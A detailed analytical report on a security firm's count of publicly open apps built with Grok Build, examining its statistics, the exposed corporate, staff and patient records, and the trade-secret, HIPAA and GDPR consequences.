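Claroc used automated screening and manual review to find out what was in the open apps, according to Popular AI. Checking the pages by hand, at a minute each, would take one person almost 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. Popular AI doesn't describe the screening program, but programs of this kind usually search a page's text and code for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and the word "confidential".

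Screening alone would give a poor estimate, because serious cases are rare. Suppose that 2% of the open apps, or about 710, hold something serious, and that a program catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would raise about 1,740 false alarms, and roughly seven in ten of its flags would be wrong. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged apps. To estimate how many serious cases the program missed, they also have to read some of the apps it did not flag.

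False alarms are a particular problem with apps like these. People trying out an app builder often fill their app with invented customers or staff, or let the AI invent them, and a made-up customer list looks much like a real one. Claroc's own two test apps were open and full of made-up records. A reviewer can check whether a company exists or whether the phone numbers look genuine, but some cases must have been hard to decide.

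The screening probably missed some exposed data too. If it used only the first page, it would not have found records that appear after a click or a search.

Claroc estimated that about one in ten of the open apps, or roughly 3,600, held sensitive or internal material. About 2%, or roughly 710, held something that Claroc rated high or critical. Between 650 and 800, or 1.8% to 2.2%, held private data. The first two percentages are round figures, so the app counts converted from them are also approximate. For example, "about one in ten" could reasonably mean anything from 8% to 12%, or about 2,800 to 4,300 apps.

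The one-in-ten estimate is the broadest. The Hacker News says it covers internal business or personal data, so a team's price list would count even if it named nobody. Private data seems to be a subset of this, though none of the coverage gives Claroc's definition. Personal data need not be private, since a sports club may willingly publish its committee members' names. If the apps that exposed private data are all among the 3,600, about 2,800 others held material that was internal or sensitive in some other way.

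The high and critical ratings measure how much harm the material could do, regardless of its kind. A confidential bid for a large contract might rate high without containing anything private, while an app that exposes one person's home address might rate lower. Still, 710 is near the middle of the range from 650 to 800, so the two estimates may cover largely the same apps, or may even be one estimate that Claroc expressed in two ways. Adding them to get about 1,400 "dangerous" apps would be a mistake.

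The coverage also doesn't report how Claroc defined "high" and "critical". Software flaws have a public scoring system, under which Lovable's missing database rules scored 9.3 out of 10 and anything from 9.0 upwards is critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what the attacker gains. The system wasn't designed to grade the contents of a web page, so Claroc had to decide for itself how serious an exposed list of passwords is compared with a sales plan.

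### How large the sample may have been

KIberblick adds that Claroc extrapolated the figure of 650 to 800 from a sample, but does not give the sample's size. If the range is an ordinary margin of error, its width gives some indication of that size.

Suppose reviewers read 2,000 open apps picked at random and found private data in 40. That is 2%, which again suggests about 710 apps in all, but luck in picking the sample could easily put the true number anywhere from about 500 to 950. A narrower range needs a larger sample. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

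n₀ = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²,

where p is the share of apps with private data and e is the margin on either side. The middle of Claroc's range is 725 apps, so p is 725/35,578, and the margin is 75 apps, so e is 75/35,578. This gives about 17,300. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of apps, and correcting for the fact that there were only 35,578 brings it down:

n = 17,300 / (1 + 17,300 / 35,578) ≈ 11,600.

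So Claroc would have had to check about a third of the open apps. A program could do that in an afternoon, but a small team would have a lot to read. Perhaps the program screened all the open apps and the reviewers used a sample to correct its errors, which can produce a narrow range with much less reading. Or the range may reflect borderline cases that some reviewers counted as private and others did not. In that case, it doesn't account for sampling error, and the true number could well lie outside it.

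Scaling up the results also requires a random sample. If the reviewers started with the apps that looked most interesting, as people looking for leaks naturally might, the estimate would be too high.

### What the archives leave out

Claroc's list leaves out published apps that never reached the passive DNS archives. It would also miss an app that people reach only through the creator's own domain, because Claroc searched for names under grok.me. There were therefore probably more than 35,578 open apps at the time of the count.

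The percentage of open apps, on the other hand, is probably too high, because closed apps are more likely to be missing from the archives. A game that its creator posts on X may get thousands of visitors, each of whom gives a sensor another chance to record the game's name, while an app set to "Only you" has one regular visitor.

Nobody outside SpaceXSI can tell how large this effect is, but it could be considerable. If Claroc's search found 90% of the open apps and only 30% of the closed ones, there would have been about 39,500 open apps and 6,600 closed ones, and the open share would be 86%. If the search found just 10% of the closed apps, the open share would fall to 66%. These detection rates are invented, but they illustrate why 94.7% is a poor guide to the choices of Grok Build's users as a whole.

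The total number of Grok projects is also unknown, as Popular AI notes. It includes apps that people made in a chat and never published, which outsiders can't count because they have no public address. The number of apps also doesn't show how many people made them, since one creator can publish a dozen and the Remix feature lets others publish copies. Claroc's figures therefore can't be used to calculate the chance that a given user of Grok Build exposed sensitive data.

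Many of the open apps, such as landing pages, were open because their creators wanted visitors. SpaceXSI's announcement of 19 August includes example apps live at their own grok.me addresses, and any that were still online in November belonged in Claroc's count of open apps. The 35,578 is therefore better read as the number of apps that strangers could open than as the number of leaks. Even the estimate of 3,600 may include a few apps whose creators knew what they were publishing and did not mind.

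Besides SpaceXSI and X, Claroc identified 30 organisations, and The Hacker News reports that 26 of them have more than 1,000 employees. A reviewer is much more likely to recognise a large company's name or logo than a small one's, and a small firm's planner may not include the firm's name at all. These figures therefore don't show that large employers are more careless. Perhaps 3,600 apps held sensitive or internal material, so Claroc probably did not identify most of the affected businesses, either because it could not or because it did not try.

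The count also doesn't show who else had visited the apps, because Claroc could see that a page loaded but had no access to records of earlier visits. SpaceXSI's servers may have kept such records. A stranger who had worked through the archives as Claroc did would stand out in them for opening thousands of unrelated apps in quick succession, but someone who opened only one or two would look like any other visitor.

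### Repeating the count

The Hacker News, Popular AI, KIberblick and 凤凰网 all repeat Claroc's figures without reporting a count of their own, and nobody else seems to have published one. Claroc also produced the earlier finding about Meta's Muse, but that concerned a different product, so it is not a second count. The 6,800 Muse links that Ofonagoro describes were hostnames in an archive, and Claroc never opened most of them. The comparable Grok figure is therefore the 43,601 hostnames under grok.me, not the 35,578 open apps.

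Repeating the Grok count would not be difficult, since a search of the archives would supply the hostnames and a short program could do the rest. The result would not match exactly, because people have published and removed apps since, but a second count made soon after Claroc's should have found a similar open share. A very different share would have been a reason to doubt Claroc's figure. This is some protection against exaggeration. Claroc has services to sell, but it would have taken a large risk with its reputation by publishing a count that any competitor could disprove within a day. It also published the figures readers need to check the 94.7%, including those for the offline addresses and the 1,993 apps that denied its researchers access.

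The estimates of what the apps held are much harder for others to check. Another researcher would need Claroc's sample and definitions, and would have to read the same strangers' private records again. Claroc has a good reason to withhold its list of hostnames, because anyone who had it could find the apps that are still open. But sharing the definitions would not create that risk. Whether a volunteer rota or a list of office birthdays counts as internal material could easily move the estimate from one app in ten to one in twenty, without anyone being dishonest. Claroc makes its money from such exposures, so it will probably tend to count these borderline cases.

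SpaceXSI could settle the number of open apps without relying on DNS, because it hosts the apps and must store each one's access setting. Its reply, as 凤凰网 reports it, disputes the description of the default but does not mention the count. This is weak evidence in Claroc's favour, because if the true share of open apps had been far below 94.7%, only SpaceXSI could have shown it, and it had a strong reason to do so.

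## Company records from SpaceXSI, X, Tesla and other employers

The 24 apps that Claroc traced to staff at SpaceXSI and X held company records, including an onboarding plan for a new hire in enterprise sales, the team that sells to large organisations. The plan was marked confidential, and Januschewsky reports that it included the addresses of internal systems. Another record was a sales map of 594 accounts and the deals in progress with them. X's staff had also published eight advertising proposals, one of which was for a US federal agency and was marked confidential. Popular AI also mentions campaign reports.

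If each proposal was a separate app, the plan, the map and the proposals account for ten of the 24 apps. The other 14 include the campaign reports, but the coverage doesn't give the number of reports or describe the remaining apps. Some of the 14 may have been as harmless as most of what Claroc found elsewhere.

Employees had a reason to use Grok Build for work. xAI's product page lists dashboards among the things the tool can make, and a sales map is a kind of dashboard.

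### What a rival could do with the sales map

In sales, an account is a customer or a company the sales team hopes to win, so the 594 accounts on the map were not people's logins, and many may never have bought anything. 凤凰网 calls them customer accounts, while Januschewsky calls them strategic accounts and says the map included the pipeline, meaning the deals the team was still working on. According to henry, SpaceXSI's internal sales tool also contained information about the team itself.

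The map would be most useful to another AI company that sells to large organisations. The rival could see which of them were considering Grok, and perhaps how far the talks had got, and make them a better offer before they signed. If the map showed which salesperson was responsible for each region, the rival would also know whom to hire away. A company on the map that learned SpaceXSI was counting on its contract by the end of the quarter would be in a strong position to ask for a discount.

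The map was an app, and whoever maintained it may have kept adding new deals. A stranger who found it could have come back every week for the latest version. A leaked spreadsheet would have gone out of date quickly, because a deal leaves the pipeline once the customer has signed or said no.

A large rival would also have reasons not to use the map. Using it could lead to a lawsuit, and an employee who shared it with colleagues would leave emails that SpaceXSI's lawyers could find. A small reseller or a salesperson working on commission might be less careful.

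### Advertising proposals and campaign reports

An advertising proposal normally sets out a campaign's cost, target audience and dates. A competing platform could use the proposals to undercut X's prices. Another advertiser could learn that X had offered someone else a lower rate and ask for the same.

The proposals could also harm the companies they were written for. A soft-drinks maker planning a launch in May would not want competitors to read about it in March. Competitors could also learn which adverts had worked from campaign reports, which usually show what an advertiser spent and how people responded. In either case, the advertiser would have done nothing wrong and might never learn that X's staff had put its plans online.

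These uses depend on details that the coverage doesn't include, such as the prices in the eight proposals, their dates, and which federal agency one of them was for. An old proposal with X's standard prices would be worth very little to anyone.

### How the onboarding plan could help a phisher

Phishing is tricking people into giving away passwords or money, usually with a message that appears to come from someone they trust. The internal addresses in the onboarding plan would help a phisher make a convincing fake, but they would not let a stranger into the systems, which presumably require a sign-in and may only be reachable from the company's network.

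The phisher could register a web address that differs from a real one by a letter or two and put a copy of the company's sign-in page there. He would then write to the new hire posing as IT, mention a system named in the plan, and ask them to sign in before Thursday's training. New employees are good targets because they expect messages from colleagues they haven't met about systems they haven't used. If the hire typed a password into the fake page, the phisher could try it on the real one.

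A hardware security key would stop this trick because it is tied to the real site's address and won't work on a copy. The coverage doesn't report whether SpaceXSI's sales staff use such keys, or whether the plan named the new hire. If it didn't, the phisher would have to find the person some other way, such as through a post announcing the new job.

### The scorecard for 22 Tesla technicians

According to henry, an exposed scorecard from a Tesla service centre listed 22 technicians by name, with figures for their efficiency and bonuses. The article's headline also mentions leaked pay and performance records from SpaceX, but the text describes such records only from Tesla. henry does not include a comment from Tesla or report who built the app, though it was probably a supervisor who wanted a neater way to track the team's results.

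Car workshops often measure efficiency by comparing the time allowed for a job with the time it took. A technician who spends 40 hours on jobs with a combined allowance of 44 hours scores

44 / 40 = 1.10, or 110%.

If Tesla's figure works like this, it depends partly on the jobs each person gets. Someone who spends the week tracing an intermittent electrical fault may look slow next to a colleague who changes tyres. A stranger reading the scorecard would lack the supervisor's knowledge of who did which job.

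A nearby garage could use the scorecard to find the fastest technicians and see what bonuses it would have to beat to hire them. Those technicians might welcome an offer, but slower ones could be turned down for jobs because a garage they applied to later might already have seen their scores, and it wouldn't have to tell them.

A technician who learns from the figures that a colleague with the same score got twice the bonus has a good argument to take to the manager. US labour law protects most private-sector employees' right to discuss their pay with each other, so it would be odd to count all such comparisons as harm. But the 22 technicians did not choose to share their figures with the whole team, let alone with everyone online.

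The scorecard would also help a phisher, because a message about a correction to last month's bonus is much more believable when it gives the right amount.

### Whether Tesla is one of the 30 organisations

Claroc identified 30 organisations besides SpaceXSI and X. Read literally, that wording puts Tesla among the 30, since it is a separate company even though Musk leads it. Tesla would then be one of the 26 with more than 1,000 employees and one of the six in the Fortune 500.

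KIberblick reports that Claroc does not name the 30, but henry names Tesla and cites Claroc's post and an Ars Technica article. Claroc may have made an exception for Tesla or counted it separately because of the link to Musk. Ars Technica, rather than Claroc, may also have identified the company.

It is therefore unclear from the coverage whether Claroc counts Tesla among the 30. It seems slightly more likely that it does, because none of the articles mentions a separate category for Tesla. Claroc's findings would involve 32 identified organisations if Tesla is one of the 30, and 33 if it is not.

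### The organisations that Claroc did not name

The six Fortune 500 companies are almost certainly among the 26 large employers, since companies with that much revenue rarely have fewer than 1,000 staff. That leaves about 20 other large organisations and four smaller ones.

According to 凤凰网, internal material from these organisations appeared in open apps. Their own employees may not have built the apps. A supplier may have made a tracker for a client's orders, or a consultant may have pasted a client's figures into a chat to get a chart. The organisation might then have trouble finding the app, because it would be in somebody else's Grok account and at an address the organisation doesn't control.

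There is a good case for withholding the names and hostnames while some of the apps may still be open. But without the names, employees and customers of the 30 organisations can't tell whether they should be worried. Journalists also can't ask the organisations whether the records were real, so for now readers have to rely on Claroc's account of this part of the findings.

### A fire-service rota and a list of job applicants

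Two other open apps held data about people who probably didn't know Grok Build was involved. One contained a fire service's shift rota, and the other contained job applicants' names and email addresses. The coverage doesn't name the employers or give the number of people affected.

The rota would be much more useful to somebody interested in one particular firefighter than to neighbouring fire services or private companies. An abusive former partner might learn from it where she will be on Friday night and when she will leave, and a burglar could work out when her home is likely to be empty. As with the sales map, an app that the service kept up to date would keep revealing this for as long as it stayed open.

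Changing the rota could do more damage than reading it. Deleting a night shift, for example, might leave the station short of people before anyone noticed. It is unknown whether a stranger could have done this.

The applicants' list is sensitive because it connects people's names and email addresses to their job applications. An applicant's current boss could learn from it that she is trying to leave, and a competing employer could contact her with its own offer.

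A fraudster could email a job applicant while posing as the company she applied to. She is already expecting an email from it, and employers do ask successful applicants for identity documents and bank details. The fraudster could ask for the same things, or for a background check fee, without needing a fake sign-in page. The applicant also has no previous emails from her future manager to compare the message with.

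The list therefore probably put people at more risk per line than the sales map did. SpaceXSI can survive losing a few deals, but an applicant who sends a copy of her passport to a fraudster may face the consequences for years. The contractor's timesheet was worse still because it exposed passwords that a stranger could try immediately.

### Exposure without reported misuse

These uses of the records are possible, but none of the coverage reports a lost deal, phishing message or fraud involving data from a Grok app. Claroc documented that the records were public, and SpaceXSI later took down the apps made by its own staff and X's.

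The lack of reported misuse is only mildly reassuring, because most misuse would be hard to trace. A rival that wins a contract doesn't disclose where it heard about the deal, and the victim of a fake job offer can't know how the fraudster got her address. On the other hand, anyone looking for company secrets would have had to search the archives for grok.me and then find a few hundred serious cases among tens of thousands of apps, and the tool had existed for only fifteen weeks. Claroc was quite possibly the first outsider to open many of these pages.

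### Could the sales map still be a trade secret?

An open app can weaken a company's legal position even if no stranger visits it. In the United States, a company can sue someone for wrongly taking or using its trade secrets only if it had protected them.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors do not know it and could not easily find it out by proper means. To win a case, the owner must also show misappropriation, which includes getting the secret through theft, bribery, spying or a broken promise of confidentiality. It can also include use of the secret by someone who knows, or ought to know, that it became available by accident or mistake.

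SpaceXSI could show fairly easily that the map was valuable, since a list of likely customers and unfinished deals is worth money to a competitor. It would be harder to show that the company took reasonable measures to protect it.

State trade-secret laws have a very similar test, and courts have long held that the measures need not be perfect. In *Rockwell v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given drawings of its parts to outside suppliers and had not always got them back, so a lower court threw out its case. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that an owner only has to take precautions that are worth their cost, and left it to a trial to decide whether Rockwell had done enough.

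SpaceXSI could argue that it had a sensible precaution in place, since it says staff accounts are set to "Only you" by default. If that was already the default when the map went online, one employee bypassed a safeguard that normally works. The company could also point to how soon it removed the map after Claroc's report. If the map was among the roughly half of apps named with four random words, SpaceXSI could add that nobody was likely to guess the address. Any confidentiality agreements its sales staff had signed would also help its case.

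A company that sues over the map would face strong counterarguments. Under the reasoning in *Rockwell*, skipping an easy precaution looks worse than skipping a burdensome one, and choosing "Invited users" would have taken the map's creator a few minutes. SpaceXSI also ran the app builder, so it could presumably have stopped staff accounts from publishing to anyone with the link, or searched its own records for open staff apps. It did neither in time, and an outside firm found 24 such apps, a number that suggests nobody was checking.

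The company's statement about staff accounts could reflect badly on it. If employees had to make the apps public on purpose, then people whom SpaceXSI and X trusted with confidential records repeatedly chose to publish them, and the companies either didn't notice or didn't object.

After Yellowfin's head of sales left to start a rival firm, the courts held in *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018) that the boat builder had not made reasonable efforts to protect its customer information. Yellowfin had restricted access to its customer records and protected them with passwords, but it had also encouraged him to keep customer information on his own phone and laptop. He had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Yellowfin had neither marked the information as confidential nor told him to secure it. SpaceXSI may be in a better position if its staff signed confidentiality agreements.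 The coverage mentions confidential markings on the onboarding plan and the federal proposal, but not on the map.

In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California court accepted that a trade secret can survive being posted on the internet if the posting is so obscure or brief that competitors do not learn of it. The association still lost, because the code it wanted to protect had already spread to many websites. The case for treating the map as secret is much stronger, provided that nobody copied it. SpaceXSI's server logs, if it kept them, would be the best evidence of whether anyone did.

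How the defendant got the map would matter too. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. The court found this improper, even though they flew in public airspace, partly because DuPont could not reasonably have been expected to put a roof over a building site. SpaceXSI could argue that searching a DNS archive for other people's apps is similar snooping. But closing an app only requires changing one setting, and a visitor who opens a public web address in a browser hasn't bypassed any barrier. A court would probably be less sympathetic to SpaceXSI than the 1970 court was to DuPont.

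So a claim against a rival that had only opened the app would probably be weak. The rule on accidents and mistakes might still apply, because the rival could hardly have believed that SpaceXSI meant to show it a list of unfinished deals.

The more likely defendant is a former employee, since most trade-secret cases are against people who once worked for or with the owner. Suppose a salesperson leaves for a competitor next year and takes the list of 594 accounts. If the map had not spread, SpaceXSI would have a reasonable case, especially if the salesperson had signed a confidentiality agreement. But the salesperson's lawyer could now argue that the company had left the same list on the open web, and cite Claroc's report as proof. The salesperson might still lose, but SpaceXSI would have to spend time and money answering an argument it could have avoided by keeping the app private.

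If X submitted its proposal to the federal agency, the agency may hold a copy that the public can request under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can withhold confidential business information, but in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court tied that protection to whether the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private. A journalist who requested the proposal could point out that X's own staff had published it.

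## Hospital and patient records, and what privacy law requires

One of the open apps held a briefing about an intensive-care patient, which according to henry contained laboratory results, imaging and ventilator status. None of the coverage identifies who built the app. It may have been a doctor or nurse trying to save time, since intensive-care staff write similar summaries at shift changes, but it could also have been a relative keeping track of the patient's treatment.

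The Hacker News reports that the briefing covered a single patient. The coverage doesn't identify the country or hospital, or mention whether the briefing included the patient's name. KIberblick refers to the patient as a woman. Januschewsky, also writing in German, uses the masculine form, which German writers often use for patients of either sex, so the two articles don't necessarily conflict.

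The headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) gives a much larger number. None of the other coverage mentions 3,784 exams, so the figure needs confirmation. It is a number of exams, not patients, and one person can have several. The exams may have been health checks that an employer arranged for its workers, in which case different rules could apply.

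It is also possible that the intensive-care patient is fictional, in which case privacy law would not matter here. Medical teachers often invent cases like this, and the coverage doesn't explain how Claroc established that the briefing was about a real person.

### Recognising a patient without a name

Deleting the name doesn't make a record anonymous if the other details fit only one person. Suppose that an intensive-care unit admits 23 patients a week, and that a briefing without a name gives the hospital, the week, and the fact that the patient is a man of 62 on a ventilator. If half the unit's patients are men, one in forty is 62 and a third need a ventilator, the chance that any other given patient fits the description is

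1/2 × 1/40 × 1/3 = 1/240.

There is only about a 9% chance that any of the 22 other patients that week also fits. A neighbour who saw the ambulance could therefore be fairly sure who the briefing was about, and could read the rest of it.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney tested this on real records in 2013. She bought a file of Washington State hospital stays, with no names in it, for $50 and compared it with 81 newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital. In 35 cases (43%), exactly one record matched the story. Intensive-care patients are probably easier than most to identify this way, because newspapers report serious crashes and shootings.

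Medical scans can also identify a patient directly, because they often include the patient's name and date of birth in a corner of the image or in the file's metadata. It is unclear whether the app held the images themselves or only written descriptions of what they showed.

If the briefing gave neither a hospital nor a date, a stranger would struggle to identify a patient from blood results and ventilator settings without another record to compare them with.

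### When HIPAA covers an app

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and healthcare providers that send claims or similar transactions electronically. Nearly every American hospital is a covered entity. The law covers "protected health information", which is identifiable information that these organisations, or companies working for them, hold about a person's health, care or payments.

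So whether HIPAA applies depends on who built the app. It applies if a nurse at an American hospital put the briefing into Grok for work, but not if the patient's sister typed in what the doctors had told her, even though the results might be identical.

Leaving out the patient's name would probably not take a nurse's app outside the law. A hospital can treat a record as de-identified if an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small, or if the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't know of any way to identify the person from what is left. The list includes phone numbers and medical record numbers, but also every date connected with the patient, except the year. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says this includes the dates of laboratory tests. A briefing for the next shift would be nearly useless without dates, so it would rarely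 pass the second test.

### The agreement a hospital needs with a software host

A company that creates, receives, stores or transmits protected health information for a covered entity, such as a hospital, is a "business associate". The hospital must have a business associate agreement with the company before giving it any patient data. This contract limits what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them and report breaches.

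HHS's guidance on cloud computing applies this to companies that host software, even if they store only encrypted records and don't have the key. It exempts conduits, such as internet providers, which keep data only as long as they need to deliver it. SpaceXSI is very unlikely to qualify as a conduit, because it hosts the finished app and Grok processes whatever the user pastes into the chat.

Without an agreement, the nurse in this example would have broken the rules before publishing anything, because sending the lab results to Grok would have disclosed them to a company that had no contract to receive them. Choosing "Only you" on the publish screen would have kept strangers out, but it wouldn't have prevented that disclosure.

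None of the coverage mentions SpaceXAI offering to sign an agreement on patient records for Grok Build. The company invites businesses on its product page to connect their data to the tool, but that does not replace such an agreement. A hospital would need one that names the app builder and covers its hosting and databases, because AI companies often sign agreements for only some of their products. SpaceXAI opened the tool to every plan in August, so a nurse can use it without the hospital's legal department knowing.

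Oregon Health & Science University settled with HHS for $2.7 million in 2016 over a similar arrangement and wider security problems. Trainee doctors had kept lists of patients in an ordinary internet storage service, and investigators found records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without an agreement with the provider.

A host that doesn't know it is storing patient records can avoid a penalty if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it, unless its ignorance came from wilful neglect. If SpaceXSI should have known from Claroc's report of 10 November that hospital data was on its servers, and the data came from an American covered entity, the 30 days end on 10 December. The company could argue that it couldn't tell from a general report about tens of thousands of apps which one to check.

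### Working the briefing through the four factors

Under HIPAA's breach rule, an impermissible use or disclosure of protected health information counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that somebody compromised the information. The hospital therefore has to assess the risk before it can decide that the patient needn't know. The rule lists at least four factors for it to consider:

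1. the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patient
2. who received or used it without authorisation
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the hospital has reduced the risk

The rule has a few narrow exceptions, such as a colleague opening the wrong chart in good faith. An app open to the whole internet doesn't fit any of them. The rule also covers only "unsecured" information, which in practice excludes properly encrypted records, but visitors could read the briefing in their browsers.

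To apply the factors, suppose that a nurse at an American hospital built the app, that the patient is real, and that the briefing gave the hospital and the test dates but no name. Suppose too that the hospital learned of the app from Claroc and closed it the same day. The coverage does not confirm any of these assumptions.

The kind of information exposed counts heavily against the hospital. Blood results, imaging and ventilator status together show how ill someone was and often why, and the dates make it easier to identify the patient. A list of appointment times without names or diagnoses would have been much easier to defend.

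Claroc is a fairly reassuring recipient because its researchers were looking for exposed data in order to report it, and a security firm that misused patient records would soon lose its customers. HHS is more reassured when the recipient has a legal duty to protect health information, as another hospital would, and finding the page did not give Claroc such a duty under HIPAA. A bigger problem is that other people may have opened the app too.

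Somebody viewed the briefing, since the coverage describes its contents. This makes the case harder than one in which police recover a stolen laptop and an examination may show that the thief never opened the files. Server logs could still help the hospital by showing how many others visited. But SpaceXSI would have to hand them over, and some of the visitors would probably be automated scanners whose owners are hard to trace.

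The hospital can reduce the risk from Claroc by getting written assurance that Claroc has deleted any copies. The hospital can't get that assurance from visitors it doesn't know about, and closing the app prevents new visits but doesn't delete copies that earlier visitors may have made.

The hospital would therefore probably have to notify the patient. That could change if complete logs showed no visitors besides the staff and Claroc, and Claroc confirmed the deletion, because the hospital would then have a decent argument that the risk was low. Without the logs, it would only be hoping that nobody else had looked, and the presumption exists to stop hospitals from relying on that.

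### The 60-day and 500-person rules

A hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. Discovery is the point when the hospital knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. The hospital is treated as knowing what any employee knows, however junior, unless that employee caused the breach.

KIberblick reports that Claroc began writing to the affected organisations on 10 November. If the hospital got its message that day, it has until 9 January 2027 to notify the patient. The letter has to describe what happened, what information was involved, and what the patient and the hospital can do about it. A patient who was recently on a ventilator may be unable to read it, so the hospital may have to write to a representative, or to the next of kin if the patient has died.

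The hospital also has to notify HHS, but the deadline depends on the size of the breach:

| People affected | Notice to HHS | Notice to the media |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | Within 60 days of the end of the year in which the hospital discovered the breach | No |
| 500 or more | At the same time as the patients, so within 60 days of discovery | Only if more than 500 live in the same state |

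If a hospital discovered in November 2026 that a breach had affected one patient, it has until 1 March 2027 to tell HHS. If the 3,784 exams in the IBTimes UK headline belonged to at least 500 patients of an American hospital, the hospital would have to tell HHS much sooner, and HHS would put the breach on its public list.

HHS has also dealt with records that became public through a home-made app or server. In 2010 a Columbia University doctor who wrote applications for NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital tried to take a personally owned server off the network, which made the records of 6,800 patients available to search engines, including their vital signs and lab results. The hospital and the university found out when someone came across a dead partner's records online. In 2014 they agreed to pay HHS a total of $4.8 million. The settlement is a poor guide to what a penalty would be here, because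 the Grok briefing involved only one patient. The case does suggest that HHS holds institutions responsible when one doctor's software project goes wrong.

### The hospital roster

Another open app let anyone search a list of more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group. Nothing in the coverage connects the group with the intensive-care briefing, and the two may come from different countries.

The hospital staff roster generally isn't protected health information under HIPAA. That term covers information about people's health, care or payment for care, and excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer. HIPAA therefore doesn't cover a nurse's name, department or extension number, or the sick note in her personnel file. If she becomes a patient at the same hospital, HIPAA does protect her medical chart.

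The roster could still lead to a breach of patient records. In 2024 HHS warned hospitals about callers who posed as employees, often from the finance department, and persuaded IT help desks to register a new phone for signing in. The callers already had details about the employees they impersonated. A searchable staff list would help callers find such details, though the help desk should also ask for something that isn't on the list.

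The coverage doesn't list the roster's fields, so it's unclear how much the roster would help. Many hospitals publish their doctors' names and specialities. Fewer name their cleaners and night porters, and hardly any would publish everyone's private phone number.

### The GDPR and the unnamed patient

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, whether a hospital, a fire service or a building contractor holds it. It applies to organisations established in the EU and to some outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and a company that handles data on its behalf is a "processor".

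A European hospital could not easily argue that the briefing was anonymous. The hospital has the patient's chart and could match the results to it, so the briefing would still be personal data for the hospital even without a name.

Article 9 bans the use of health data unless one of several exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or the need to provide medical care. The medical exception covers a handover briefing that staff with a duty of confidentiality prepare for each other, but not showing that briefing to strangers.

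Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR could apply to a relative who built the app. It exempts purely personal and household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, a Swedish church volunteer had made a web page about her colleagues and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. The court held that this was health data, and that the household exemption doesn't cover a page open to an indefinite number of people. A relative who keeps the app to herself is probably exempt, but she may not be if she makes it available to anyone with the link, even if she meant only her family to read it.

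### Whose decision counts under Article 25

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by default. Januschewsky explains this to mean that the most privacy-friendly setting must already be on when a person starts using a product, which is close to what the article requires. The duty falls on the controller, which for the briefing would normally be the hospital. The GDPR only encourages software makers to take data protection into account, so an app builder that starts with "Anyone with the link" does not necessarily violate Article 25, even though it seems to.

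A European hospital that let its staff use Grok Build would be responsible for changing the default setting or choosing another tool, even though SpaceXSI picked the default. SpaceXSI has direct duties as a processor, including a duty to keep the data secure, but it is less clear whether a preselected option breaches that duty.

The article also specifies that personal data must not, by default, become accessible "to an indefinite number of natural persons" without "the individual's intervention". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, takes "the individual" to mean the person the data is about, which for the briefing is the patient. SpaceXSI's reply that creators have to go through several steps to publish doesn't help much here, because a nurse can complete them all without the patient's agreement.

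### The 72-hour deadline and the patient's notice

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is any breach of security that leads, by accident or unlawfully, to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it, whether or not a hacker is involved. Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The controller doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but must still keep a record of it.

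If a European hospital opened Claroc's message at three o'clock on Tuesday 10 November and could see that the briefing was real, it had until three o'clock that Friday to notify its data protection authority under Article 33 of the GDPR. It probably would not have known by then who had visited the app, but it could send the details in stages and explain any delay.

Article 34 also requires the hospital to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Exposing an identifiable patient's intensive-care results would probably meet that test. The hospital would not have to notify them if it had encrypted the data, or if it had since made the high risk unlikely. It may make a public announcement instead if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, but that exception would not apply to a single patient whose address the hospital has.

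The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Organisations would have to report a breach to the regulator only if the risk was high, and would have 96 hours to do so. A hospital would probably still have to report the briefing, but might not have to report the staff roster. The change doesn't seem to have taken effect, because KIberblick still gave the deadline as 72 hours on 12 November 2026. A separate regulation on how national authorities cooperate in cross-border cases applies from April 2027, but it doesn't alter the duty to report breaches.

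### The employer, the employee and the platform

Both laws put most of the responsibility on the organisation. Under HIPAA, a hospital has to train its staff, discipline those who break its privacy rules, and notify patients if their records are breached. A nurse who misread the publish screen and published the briefing by mistake might lose her job but would be unlikely to face a penalty from HHS. Criminal liability is possible for people who knowingly obtain or disclose patient records in violation of the law.

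European courts have also been reluctant to let employers blame their staff. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid damages just by showing that an employee ignored its instructions. An employee who uses the data for private purposes may become a controller herself, but a supervisor who builds a rota to do his job is still acting for his employer, even if he picked the tool himself.

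Regulators usually ask what the employer had done beforehand, such as whether it told staff which tools they could use and gave them a decent alternative. They ask this even when the employer might reasonably object that it can't protect data in an app it has never heard of. Staff will find another way to share a rota if the approved one requires a form and a three-week wait.

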